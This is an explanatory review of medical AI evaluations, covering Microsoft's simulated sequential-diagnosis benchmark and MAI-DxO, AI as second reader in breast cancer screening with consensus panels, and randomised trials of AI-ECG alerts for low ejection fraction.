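Across all scans, about six in seven alarms are false, which would waste radiologists' time and might teach them to ignore the alarm. On deferred scans, most alarms are real. But when the second model agrees with the first on a deferred scan, the first is still wrong about a quarter of the time, and that share could be higher if both models tend to get the same hard scans wrong. Agreement therefore wouldn't justify cancelling a biopsy, though disagreement would strengthen the case for one, and the biopsy could also show which model was right.

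## Simulated work-ups in which a model orders tests before it decides

Exam questions and most written cases supply all the test results at the start, so they can't show whether a model would have ordered those tests itself. A hospital that wants to send cases for tests needs to know whether a system can choose a useful test and recognise when it has enough information to stop. Microsoft built a simulation called the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark to measure both abilities. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduced it, together with a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. *Science* published a later version of the study, with newer models and a second set of cases, on 22 October 2026.

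### How the simulation releases information

The original benchmark has 304 cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The journal chooses such cases because they are difficult and instructive. A physician or an AI system starts each case with a summary of two or three sentences. One describes a 52-year-old man in an Argentine hospital with a fever, low blood oxygen, cloudy patches on his lung scans and an unusually high proportion of red blood cells.

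From there, the physician or system can ask questions about the patient's history and examination, order specific tests, or give a final diagnosis, which ends the case. A language model called the gatekeeper answers the requests. It has the whole case file, including the diagnosis, but releases a finding only when a question or test would have revealed it. It refuses vague requests such as "blood work" and does not interpret results.

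In early trials, physicians and models often requested tests that the real patient had never had. At first, the gatekeeper replied that these results were not available, which implied that the request was off track. Nori and colleagues therefore had the gatekeeper invent a plausible result that fitted the rest of the case, without revealing that it was invented. Physicians then reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, including both real and invented results. They flagged eight as possible problems and decided that none had given away the diagnosis.

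Another model, the judge, scores the final diagnosis against the published one from 1 to 5. A score of 4 means that the main disease is right but a minor detail is missing or slightly wrong, so treatment would hardly change. Scores of 4 and 5 count as correct. Microsoft's own physicians independently graded 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the judge's grading on five. In four of those, they thought the grading was too strict.

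The simulation also adds up the cost of each work-up. A visit costs $300 however many questions it includes, and ends when the physician or system orders a test. Software matches each test to a US billing code and looks up the price in a large health system's 2023 price list. Running the AI adds about 15 cents per case.

### Five roles and three possible moves

MAI-DxO is a panel made from a single language model that plays five roles, like the role-playing systems in the previous section. Unlike those systems, which can only reinterpret the record they receive, it can request new facts.

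| Role | Task |
|---|---|
| Dr. Hypothesis | Lists the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding |
| Dr. Test-Chooser | Picks up to three tests that best distinguish between the leading diagnoses |
| Dr. Challenger | Looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and suggests tests that could disprove it |
| Dr. Stewardship | Suggests cheaper ways to get the same information and vetoes expensive tests that are unlikely to help |
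| Dr. Checklist | Checks that the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent |

After the roles debate, the panel chooses whether to ask a question, order tests or give a diagnosis. It can see the estimated price of the tests it has chosen and cancel some before they are run.

One case shows how a cheap question can replace expensive tests. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer and become intoxicated. When OpenAI's o3 model worked alone, its working diagnosis was antibiotic poisoning. It ordered a brain MRI and an EEG, among other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431.

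In the panel's first round, Dr. Hypothesis suggested that the patient might have been exposed to a poison inside the hospital. The panel asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests, and the patient admitted drinking it. A blood test for toxic alcohols then found raised acetone, and the panel made the right diagnosis for $795. The test also gave the doctors evidence they could check without trusting either the patient or the model.

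Nori and colleagues argue that o3 alone chose tests without weighing the value of information, ordering ones that seemed reasonable instead of those that would reduce uncertainty most for their price. The panel comes closer, but it commits to a diagnosis once its certainty passes a fixed threshold, whereas under the expected-loss rule the decision to stop also depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

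Suppose the system in the lung-nodule example stops testing when it is 90% certain. If a nodule has an 8% chance of being cancer, the system is 92% certain that it is harmless and stops, although a biopsy would reduce the expected loss from 8 to 4.6. If the chance is 60%, the system keeps testing, although a biopsy would raise the expected loss from 8 with immediate surgery to 8.8. A stopping rule for hospital use would need to account for the harm of each possible mistake as well as the system's certainty, and it would need probabilities that match how often the diagnoses turn out to be right.

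### What the first version found about cost

The preprint tested MAI-DxO at several budget settings. At the cheapest setting, the system diagnosed from the opening summary alone. At the next, it could ask questions but not order tests. Other settings allowed tests with or without a spending limit. The most expensive setting ran several panels separately on the same case, and a further panel chose the final diagnosis. Its cost included each test once, even if more than one panel ordered it.

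| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians working alone | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, limited budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

With the limited budget, MAI-DxO was about as accurate as o3 alone for less than a third of the cost. Removing the limit added two percentage points for another $2,339 per case, or about $117,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. That estimate is very uncertain because two points on 304 cases is only six patients. Running several panels added another 3.6 points at about $68,000 for each additional correct diagnosis.

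The panel without a budget limit made most of the models significantly more accurate. With o3 and the smaller o4-mini, the saving was statistically significant but the accuracy gain was not. For models that are already strong, the preprint therefore gives better evidence that a panel can avoid unnecessary tests than that it can improve diagnostic accuracy.

### The results in *Science*

The version in *Science* used OpenAI's newer GPT-5 for its main results and let physicians consult textbooks and the internet. MAI-DxO diagnosed 83.2% of the journal cases correctly and the physicians 36.1%, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. On 325 emergency cases, it scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%.

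Reference materials made a large difference to the physicians, who scored only 22.3% on the journal cases without them, according to Spider's Web's *Nowa AI Microsoftu zmiażdżyła lekarzy w testach. Wyniki przerażają* (2026). The physicians also worked on fewer journal cases than MAI-DxO. Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka doktorları geride bıraktı! Teşhis testinde yüzde 83 başarı* notes that they were given only the 56 cases that Microsoft had set aside while developing the system. This probably didn't give MAI-DxO an advantage, because the AI systems in the preprint tended to score slightly higher on those 56 cases than on all 304.

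Microsoft estimates that MAI-DxO's tests cost between a third and a half as much as the physicians' tests. But the highest accuracy and the lowest cost came from different settings. Türkiye Gazetesi reports that a setting weighted more toward cost scored about 81% on the journal cases and cut the cost by more than half.

The setting that scored 83.2% appears to have cost about $5,400 per case. That is nearly twice what the physicians in the new study spent, if they spent about as much as those in the preprint. The physicians in the new study could look things up, though, and may have ordered more tests as a result, which would narrow the difference.

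### How much the panel adds to the base model

GPT-5 alone, with a short prompt, scored 78.9% on the journal cases at about $8,400 per case, according to UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*. The panel cut the cost by about $3,000 per case and raised accuracy by about four points. The base model therefore accounts for about 43 of the 47 points by which MAI-DxO outscored the physicians.

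The panel's effect varied widely between models. The table combines the figures from UA.News with Inc. Russia's figures for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026.

| Model and cases | Model alone | With the MAI-DxO panel |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, journal cases | 46.4% | nearly 69% |
| GPT-5, journal cases | 78.9% | 83.2% |
| GPT-5.5, journal cases | 72% | nearly 87% |
| GPT-5.5, emergency cases | about 85% | about 85% |

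GPT-5.5 did worse than the older GPT-5 when it worked alone, but better with the panel. One possible reason is that the short prompt suited GPT-5.5 less well. In the preprint, this prompt contained little more than instructions for requesting tests and gathering enough information. A single model with more careful instructions might achieve some of the panel's gain, so the comparison doesn't show how much the five separate roles contribute.

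In the emergency cases, the panel improved neither accuracy nor cost significantly. According to Inc. Russia, Microsoft replied that gains naturally shrink as models approach the highest possible accuracy, and that the panel is meant to improve accuracy and cost together. The first point could explain the accuracy result, but not why the panel saved little money on emergency patients after saving thousands of dollars per patient in the journal's cases. Emergency patients may need fewer expensive tests, which would leave the panel less to cut.

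The highest possible score on the emergency cases is also uncertain, because some of the reference diagnoses were wrong. The cases come from MIMIC-IV-ED, a database of emergency visits to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Clinicians reviewed 71 records and corrected the reference diagnosis in 13, according to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026). If the same share of all reference diagnoses were wrong, a perfect diagnostician would score about 82%, less than GPT-5.5's 85%. The unreviewed diagnoses may be more accurate than the reviewed ones, or many of the corrections may have been too small to affect the scoring. GPT-5.5 may also have gained credit for repeating some of the mistakes made by the doctors who recorded the diagnoses.

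### Invented results may be too reliable

When the gatekeeper invents a test result, that result is a model's estimate of what the test would have found rather than a measurement from the patient. Because the gatekeeper has the final diagnosis when it writes the result, it will rarely produce the misleading results that real tests sometimes give.

A gatekeeper that always supplies the result matching the true diagnosis could make testing look more useful than it is. In the worked example, the biopsy was sometimes wrong, and its value was 9.8. If it were always right, its value would be 13, about a third more. A system tuned in such a simulation could learn to rely too much on a single result and skip the second test that would have exposed a false alarm.

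The models in the preprint might also share errors, because the gatekeeper, the judge and the best diagnostic model all came from OpenAI. If they were wrong in the same way about how a disease affects a blood test, the gatekeeper might invent a result that pointed the diagnostic model to the right diagnosis but misled a physician.

Nori and colleagues defend the invented results by arguing that the alternative gave away clues and discouraged reasonable lines of inquiry. Their review of 508 replies supports the claim that the gatekeeper doesn't leak diagnoses. But the reviewers were looking for inappropriate replies, so the review couldn't show how often a real test would have given a different result. A separate score for cases in which the system used only recorded findings would show how much the invented ones matter.

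### Tests without harm and patients who always answer

The simulation charges for tests in dollars, and Nori and colleagues treat price as a rough stand-in for burdens such as invasiveness and waiting. But price can be a poor guide to harm. A lung biopsy can make the lung collapse, for example, but the simulation counts only the bill. The researchers acknowledge in their preprint that a practical system would have to consider risk, discomfort, delay, and whether the hospital can do the test. Leaving out a test's harms makes testing seem worthwhile for too many patients.

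The choice of cases has a similar effect. None of the journal's patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so the preprint couldn't measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in someone who didn't have it. The emergency set is closer to ordinary practice, but it includes only admitted patients with a clear complaint and a final diagnosis. According to Libnanews, the set also leaves out patients who went straight to intensive care. Neither set shows what MAI-DxO would do with the many emergency patients who need reassurance and no further tests.

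The gatekeeper also answers every clear question, whereas a real patient might forget a symptom, refuse a test or lie. The man who drank hand sanitizer admitted it as soon as the panel asked. Another patient might have denied it, and the panel would have had to order the blood test on suspicion alone. The simulation used only text, so nobody examined a patient or read a scan. Like o1 in the emergency room, the system relied on clinicians to have already put what they saw and heard into words.

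### The doctors missing from the comparison

The simulation compares MAI-DxO with general physicians working alone, although hospitals usually send such difficult cases to specialists or teams. Of the 21 physicians in the preprint, 17 worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They had no time limit, but the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as they could, which may have encouraged them to hurry. They averaged 11.8 minutes per case.

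Nori and colleagues reply that they recruited generalists because no single doctor could master the whole range of cases. They acknowledge that these doctors would normally refer complex patients to specialists, and they leave open whether AI should be compared with individuals or with hospital teams. In Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica*, Dominic King, who leads Microsoft AI's health division, points to the growing gap between demand for medical expertise and its supply. A clinic with no specialist nearby may have to choose between the system and one general physician.

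A hospital that can assemble a panel needs to know how the model compares with a panel. Pooling physicians' diagnoses worked well on the Human Diagnosis Project's simpler cases, but nobody has reported a similar test on Microsoft's benchmark. Pooling would also be harder on that benchmark, because physicians who ask different questions will end up with different facts.

The benchmark doesn't let a physician or a system refer the patient to someone else. Each must keep investigating or commit to a diagnosis. The benchmark therefore measures how well a system uses tests, but not whether it would recognise a case it should hand over to a specialist.

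### The planned study with real patients

Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess, the hospital that supplied the emergency records. Lapid reports in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* that the researchers will first test whether it can triage patients in the emergency department's waiting room. Spider's Web reports that King expects testing to start within a few months.

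Patients who agree to take part will interact with the system directly while they receive their usual care, including triage, tests, treatment and the discharge decision. The researchers will compare the system's recommendations with the decisions of doctors working independently. Patients will answer for themselves and the test results will be real, which would remove two weaknesses of the simulation. Google has already used its diagnostic system AMIE in real urgent-care visits with the same hospital. Doctors watched the conversations live, according to Inc. Russia.

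Running MAI-DxO alongside usual care protects patients from its mistakes, but limits what researchers can learn about its choice of tests. If it recommends a scan that the doctors don't order, the researchers won't have a result to show whether the scan would have helped. They could follow the patient to see whether a missed disease appears later, or ask other doctors whether the scan was reasonable, but asking other doctors would measure only whether they agree with the model.

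## Breast screening records with second readers and consensus panels

Many breast screening programmes already send hard cases to a panel instead of a single clinician, and later diagnoses show which women had cancer. Researchers can therefore use the programmes' records to study how a panel responds to a model's warning and, with long enough follow-up, whether the panel was right.

### How double reading with arbitration works

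In double reading with arbitration, two readers judge each mammogram (a breast X-ray) separately, and a third reader or a group settles disagreements. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes the version at a Stockholm hospital, where two radiologists meet as a consensus panel. The paper's trial, ScreenTrustCAD, added a model as a third reader for 55,581 women.

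| Step | What happens | Women who went on to the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reading | Two radiologists and the model each mark the mammogram normal or abnormal, without seeing one another's answers | 6,002 |
| Consensus | Two radiologists discuss every mammogram with at least one abnormal mark and decide whether to recall the woman | 1,716 |
| Further imaging | Recalled women have special X-ray views, ultrasound or both | 414 |
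| Biopsy | A pathologist examines the tissue | 269 had cancer |

The panel may include one of the original readers, because the hospital uses whoever is available. It judges the same images as they did and gets new evidence only if it recalls the woman. If it does not recall her, nobody learns at the time whether that was right. If she did have a tumour, it may show up at the next screening or as an interval cancer, which is one diagnosed after a screening that did not detect it and before the next is due.

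Programmes differ in which mammograms they send to a consensus panel. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) studied two London centres of Britain's National Health Service (NHS). One sends mammograms to the panel only when the two readers disagree, so cases that both readers want to recall skip it. The other sends every case that at least one reader wants to recall. Neither centre's panel sees a cancer that both readers miss, and the hybrid confirmation tree has the same weakness.

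### CoDoC and the choice between a model and a whole procedure

CoDoC, which Google's researchers published in 2023, is an early system that defers to a clinical procedure like this one. It works alongside a diagnostic model without changing it and does not use the images. According to DeepMind's *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, it learns from three facts about each past case: the model's confidence score between 0 and 1, the clinicians' interpretation, and whether the patient had the disease, as determined by a biopsy or later follow-up. A few hundred cases are usually enough for CoDoC to estimate how the model's accuracy compares with the clinicians' at each score. For a new patient, it uses the score to decide whether to accept the model's answer or defer.

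Suppose a programme assigns a loss of 1 to each needless recall and 20 to each missed cancer. Among 1,000 past mammograms with scores near 0, two women had cancer. The model called all 1,000 normal, for a loss of 40. The readers found one of the cancers but recalled 25 healthy women, for a loss of 45, so CoDoC would leave these mammograms to the model. Among another 1,000 with scores just above the model's cut-off, 100 women had cancer. The model called all 1,000 abnormal, for a loss of 900. The readers missed 20 cancers and recalled 150 healthy women, for a loss of 550, so CoDoC would defer these to the readers.

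Leaving the low-scoring cases to the model spares 25 healthy women a recall but misses one more cancer. The programme can offset this loss if the model detects cancers that the readers missed among the highest-scoring cases.

In *Enhancing diagnostic accuracy of medical AI systems via selective deferral to clinicians* (2023), Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues tested the method on records from a UK screening programme. Compared with double reading with arbitration, it produced 25% fewer false positives while finding as many cancers, and reduced the image reading needed from clinicians by 66%. It also produced 40% fewer false positives than the model alone, so clinicians improved on the model in the cases deferred to them. When the researchers moved the system to a new population where the model did much worse, 40 local cases were enough to retrain the deferral rule.

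These results come from a simulation on past records, and DeepMind calls the work theoretical. The readers had judged an ordinary mix of mammograms with no model involved, so their accuracy could be different on the cases CoDoC defers to them. No one appears to have published a prospective test of CoDoC.

Screening in Germany provides the closest evidence from practice. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* simulated a similar system, in which a model classifies mammograms as normal when it is confident and refers the rest to a radiologist. A "safety net" alerts the radiologist to mammograms that the model is confident are suspicious. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports on 260,739 examinations with both functions in use. The model tagged 154,891 of them as normal, but 8,032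 of those still went to a consensus group. The group recalled 1,905 women, of whom 20 had cancer, or about 1%. Most of the group's recalls after a "normal" tag were therefore unnecessary, as CoDoC's method assumes.

Radiologists saw a safety-net warning in 2,233 examinations and accepted it in 1,077. The accepted warnings led to 541 recalls, and 204 of the recalled women (38%) had cancer. The number of accepted warnings doesn't show how many cancers there were in the 1,156 examinations where radiologists rejected the warning.

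### Stockholm panels recalled few women on the model's word alone

In ScreenTrustCAD, unlike in the CoDoC simulation, the panel could see the model's score for the whole examination, its outline around each suspicious area and its score for each area. The trial's protocol, Capio S:t Göran Hospital's *Artificial Intelligence in a Population-based Breast Cancer Screening* (2022), ruled out interim checks of the model's accuracy so that the results would not influence how much the radiologists trusted the model. The model came from Lunit, a Korean company that helped fund the trial.

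Dembrower and colleagues compared which cancers would have reached the panel under different combinations of readers. One radiologist and the model led to 261 diagnoses, two radiologists to 250, and the model alone to 246. Human panels made the recall decisions even in the model-alone comparison.

*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, a later analysis by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, covers 54,991 women and groups the panel's decisions by who had flagged the mammogram as abnormal. The last column is calculated from their counts.

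| Who flagged the mammogram | Flagged | Recalled | Cancers among recalled women | Cancers per 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) | 5 |
| The model only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) | 10 |
| Two radiologists, not the model | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) | 14 |
| One radiologist and the model | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25.0%) | 97 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34.2%) | 283 |

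The panel was three times as likely to recall a woman when only one radiologist had flagged her mammogram as when only the model had. Yet flags from the model alone led to the detection of twice as many cancers as flags from one radiologist alone. Cancer was also much more likely when a radiologist and the model both flagged a mammogram than when two radiologists flagged it and the model did not. The effective-number formula would predict this if two radiologists share more mistakes with each other than with the model.

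The table also shows that the two radiologists' flags led to more needless recalls than the model's. The panel would have recalled 730 women and found 217 cancers if it had reviewed only the model's flags, compared with 1,267 women and 216 cancers if it had reviewed only the radiologists'.

These figures don't prove that the panel dismissed cancers. Of the 1,886 women whom only the model flagged, 1,800 had no further tests, so the 22% describes only the women the panel chose for testing. A panel that made no mistakes could have produced the same figures if those 1,886 women had included 19 with fairly clear cancers and almost no one else of concern. Dembrower and colleagues suspect that radiologists rely less on a model than on a colleague. But AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that they also acknowledge another possible explanation, that the signs the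 model picks up may be less obvious to a radiologist. They planned to count the cancers that appeared within 12 and 23 months, which would help show whether the panel had dismissed any, but they don't appear to have published the results.

### A live second look in Aberdeen

de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, found almost the same pattern with a different model, Mia, in the Scottish city of Aberdeen. Double reading and arbitration went ahead as usual for 10,889 women, and nobody saw the model's results until the readers had made their final decision. The model then recommended recalling 1,345 women whom the readers had cleared. Two or three arbiters looked at these mammograms again, recalled 55 women (4.1%) and found 11 cancers, or 20% of those recalled. Seven of the 11 were invasive.

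In ordinary arbitration, the panel had already decided against recalling four of the 11 women. The images had not changed, so the model's flag, or just the second look, led to a different decision. The flags therefore corrected some of the panel's mistakes.

The arbiters spent no more than 30 seconds on 63% of the flagged mammograms and recalled fewer than 1% of those women, compared with 31% when they took more than two minutes. Some harmless findings are easy to recognise, so the quick decisions weren't necessarily careless. Among the cases they dismissed, the reason was no noticeable change since an earlier mammogram in 53.6%, a benign appearance in 30.2% and a calcified blood vessel in 7.0%.

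Three-year follow-up of the dismissed women is not yet available. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports that the randomised MASAI trial found no more interval cancers with AI than with standard double reading. However, the trial compared whole screening procedures, not a panel's decisions about individual flags.

### The cancers that NHS panels dismissed

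Warren and colleagues avoided waiting for outcomes by using old mammograms from women whose later health they already knew. They counted a woman as having cancer if a pathologist had confirmed it within 39 months of the screening, so the reference standard did not depend on the panel's opinion. After exclusions, the study covered 45,602 women, of whom 723 had cancer.

The researchers compared the original pair of human readers with the original first reader paired with a model from Google. Then 22 NHS readers, working in changing pairs, arbitrated the 8,732 cases that the centres' own rules would have sent to a panel. The table gives numbers of cancers calculated from the published percentages.

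| When doctors found the cancer | Total | Flagged by two humans | Recalled after arbitration | Flagged by human or model | Recalled after arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the screening in question | 352 | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Between screenings | 136 | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| At the next screening | 235 | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |

The top row favours the human readers, because doctors found these cancers at the time as a result of those readers' flags. The other two rows show whether the model could have led to earlier diagnoses. With the model as second reader, 124 of these cancers found later reached the panel, compared with 51 with two human readers. The panels kept 21 (41%) of the cancers flagged by the human pair but only 31 (25%) of those flagged when the model was one of the readers, either because they trusted the model less or because the additional cancers were harder to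 see.

After arbitration, 356 of the 723 cancers were recalled in the model's arm and 347 in the human arm, which is not a significant difference. A companion study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, had estimated that using a model as second reader would raise cancer detection before arbitration by 18% to 20%. Studies that leave out the panel can greatly overstate how much a programme would gain from a better reader.

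Warren and colleagues counted 93 women with cancer whom the model had flagged and the panels had sent home. Doctors found 13 of these cancers at the original screening, 28 between screenings and 52 at the next screening. The panels correctly overruled the model on 2,307 of the 3,124 healthy women it had flagged.

### Whether the panels were right to overrule the model

The NHS panels were usually right when they overruled the model, sparing about 25 healthy women a recall for every cancer they dismissed. But if the benefit of finding one of these cancers earlier outweighs the harm of 25 needless recalls, the programme would have done better to accept all the model's flags. A needless recall usually means extra images and worry, but in Stockholm about one in ten women recalled needlessly also had a biopsy.

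Some of the 93 recalls might not have found the cancer anyway. For 84 of the women, the researchers could compare the areas the model had marked with the tumour's true position. The model had marked only the right place in 24 women, the right place and others in 20, and one of several tumours in four. In the other 36, it had marked the wrong place. A panel that judged a harmless spot harmless was right about the spot, even though the woman had cancer elsewhere. If only the 48 cancers that the model had at least partly located count as losses, the panels spared 48 healthy women from recall for each cancer lost.

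The panels could compare the new mammogram with one from the previous screening round, whereas the model analysed only the new one. This comparison is useful because most unchanged spots are harmless, but Warren and colleagues suggest that the panels may have dismissed some flagged cancers because they saw no change. Earlier images were available for 75% of the 93 dismissed cancers, compared with about 50% of all the cases the panels arbitrated with the model's results.

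The NHS pairs also lacked information that might have helped them. They saw boxes around suspicious areas but no scores, so a barely suspicious area looked the same as one the model rated as almost certainly cancer. The software also didn't show whether it had found a mass or calcium deposits. The readers had trained with a ten-minute video and 100 cases with known outcomes, and only one of them had used AI before. Of the 21 who answered a survey, 15 said they "somewhat trusted" the model, and 12 thought it flagged too many calcium deposits. The Stockholm panels did see scores but recalled few women on the model's flag alone, so scores may not be enough to change a panel's decisions.

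Xi and Golden (2026), in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, conclude that researchers should work on trust and on explaining the model's results. They work for Google, which built the model. More trust alone would be a poor remedy, because readers who accepted more flags would also recall more of the 2,307 healthy women. The panels need a way to tell correct flags from false ones. It might help to give readers regular feedback on which dismissed flags later proved to be cancer, as Warren and colleagues suggest.

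A panel also cannot find a cancer that is not visible in the image. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists looked back at the screening images of 46 women with interval cancers and classified 41% of them as true negatives, meaning that the cancer was not visible even in hindsight. The NHS study also used old cases, so its readers knew that a mistake would not harm a patient. A prospective British trial called EDITH will compare several AI tools at 30 sites. O'Hare's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists* reports that Fiona Gilbert, a Cambridge radiologist who took part in the NHS study, expects that study's results to help determine how EDITH handles cases in which a model flags a mammogram that the human reader considers normal.

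Women whose flags a panel dismisses still have a higher risk of cancer than other women screened. Of the 2,400 women whose flags the NHS panels overruled, 80 (3.3%) had a cancer that doctors found between screenings or at the next one, about four times the rate among all women in the study. A panel that can only recall a woman or have her wait three years for her next screening has no good way to act on that higher risk. Warren and colleagues suggest earlier follow-up or additional imaging for some women, either of which would give doctors new evidence instead of another opinion on the same mammogram.

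## Clinical trials in which a model's alert leads to a diagnostic test

Offering extra imaging to women with a suspicious mammogram is one example of a design that researchers have tested in several randomised trials. A cheap model reads data that a hospital already collects and flags a small share of patients, who then have a more accurate and more expensive test. In principle, nobody has to decide whether to believe the model, because the test shows whether the patient has the disease.

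The NewYork-Presbyterian hospital system describes an emergency patient whom doctors treated for asthma and discharged. As part of a trial, a model called EchoNext had read his electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and rated him high risk. A follow-up echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, showed advanced heart muscle disease. A second doctor reading the same emergency notes might well have agreed that he had asthma.

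### How many tests it takes to find one case

If 200 of 10,000 patients have a disease, a model with a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 89% flags 144 of the sick patients and 1,078 of the 9,800 healthy ones. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar sensitivity and specificity for an ECG model. If the hospital tests every flagged patient and the test is always right, it does 1,222 tests to find 144 cases, or about 8.5 tests per case. Testing everyone would take 50 tests per case.

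With *p* for the share of patients who have the disease, *Se* for the model's sensitivity and *Sp* for its specificity, the number of tests per case found is

1 + [(1 − *p*) × (1 − *Sp*)] / (*p* × *Se*)

The table keeps the sensitivity at 72% and changes the other two values.

| Patients with the disease | Specificity | Sick patients flagged | Healthy patients flagged | Tests per case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
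| 100 (1%) | 89% | 72 | 1,089 | 16.1 |
| 100 (1%) | 95% | 72 | 495 | 7.9 |
| 200 (2%) | 89% | 144 | 1,078 | 8.5 |
| 200 (2%) | 95% | 144 | 490 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 (10%) | 89% | 720 | 990 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 (10%) | 95% | 720 | 450 | 1.6 |

When a disease is rare, nearly all the tests go to healthy people, so a small improvement in specificity avoids many tests. A hospital can raise the specificity of an existing model by flagging only higher scores, but it will then miss more cases. If 2% of patients are sick and a stricter cut-off raised the specificity to 95% but lowered the sensitivity to 50%, the hospital would need 5.9 tests to find each case instead of 8.5, but would find 44 fewer cases.

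A flag can also justify a test that would not be worthwhile for the average patient. In this population, a flag raises the chance of disease from 2% to 11.8%. The biopsy in the earlier lung-nodule example was worth doing when the chance of disease was between 4.3% and 57%, so with the same harms and prices it would be justified only for flagged patients. But the model does not flag 56 sick patients, so they are not tested, and its misses stay hidden at least until those patients develop symptoms. The follow-up test reveals only the model's false alarms.

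### EAGLE and the patients whom nobody tested

The best-known trial of this kind is EAGLE, which Yao and colleagues (2021) report in *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction*. The ejection fraction is the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat, and in the trial 50% or less counted as low. A low ejection fraction is treatable but often causes no clear symptoms early on. An echocardiogram readily diagnoses it but takes more time and resources than an ECG, as Mayo Clinic's *Trial demonstrates early AI-guided detection of heart disease in routine practice* explains.

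Yao and colleagues randomly assigned 120 primary care teams to receive the model's reading of their patients' ECGs or to continue with usual care. The 22,641 patients had no earlier diagnosis of heart failure, and their doctors had ordered the ECGs as part of routine care. Within 90 days, doctors newly diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 2.1% of patients in the alert group and 1.6% in the usual-care group, or about one extra diagnosis for every 200 patients. The share of all patients who had an echocardiogram was similar in the two groups, at 19.2% and 18.2%.

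The model flagged about 6% of patients. It also ran on the ECGs of the usual-care group without showing doctors the results, so the flagged patients in both groups can be compared. Among flagged patients, 49.6% in the alert group had an echocardiogram, compared with 38.1% in the usual-care group. About half of the flagged patients in the alert group, roughly 350 people, did not have the test that the alert recommended.

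*Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* describes how each positive result went to the clinician by email, with further emails if the clinician neither ordered an echocardiogram nor gave a reason for declining. When clinicians did not order the test, it was therefore not because they had overlooked a line in the record. The trial left the final choice to the clinician's judgement, according to a later analysis, *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*. Some clinicians who declined will have had good reasons, such as a patient too ill to benefit from treatment.

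The results suggest that many of the untested patients had a low ejection fraction. For every 100 flagged patients, the alerts led to 11.5 more echocardiograms and 5 more diagnoses, so about 43% of the extra tests found the condition. Under usual care, about 38% of the tests doctors chose to order found it. If one in five of the 350 untested patients had a low ejection fraction, doctors missed 70 cases, more than the roughly 60 that the alerts added. Although EAGLE was meant to replace an opinion with a measurement, a single clinician still decided whether to order the test.

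### Two newer trials of the same design

Tsai and colleagues repeated the experiment with 13,631 inpatients treated by non-cardiologists at a Taiwanese hospital. They randomised patients by medical record number, so the same doctor could receive alerts for some patients but not others. Within 30 days, doctors diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 1.5% of the alert group and 1.1% of the usual-care group. The table compares the flagged patients in the two trials. The Taiwanese figures and the last row are calculated from the published results.

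| Flagged patients | EAGLE, alert | EAGLE, usual care | Taiwan, alert | Taiwan, usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had an echocardiogram | 49.6% | 38.1% | 36.7% | 42.5% |
| Newly diagnosed with a low ejection fraction | 19.5% | 14.5% | 12.6% | 8.6% |
| Echocardiograms per new diagnosis | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 5.0 |

Doctors in EAGLE found more cases by testing more of the flagged patients, while doctors in the Taiwan trial found more despite testing slightly fewer. In an unplanned analysis, Tsai and colleagues found that 29.3% of flagged patients in the alert group saw a cardiologist, compared with 23.5% under usual care. The cardiologists may have chosen better whom to test, but this explanation is tentative because the analysis was unplanned. Still, 398 of the 629 flagged patients in the alert group had no echocardiogram.

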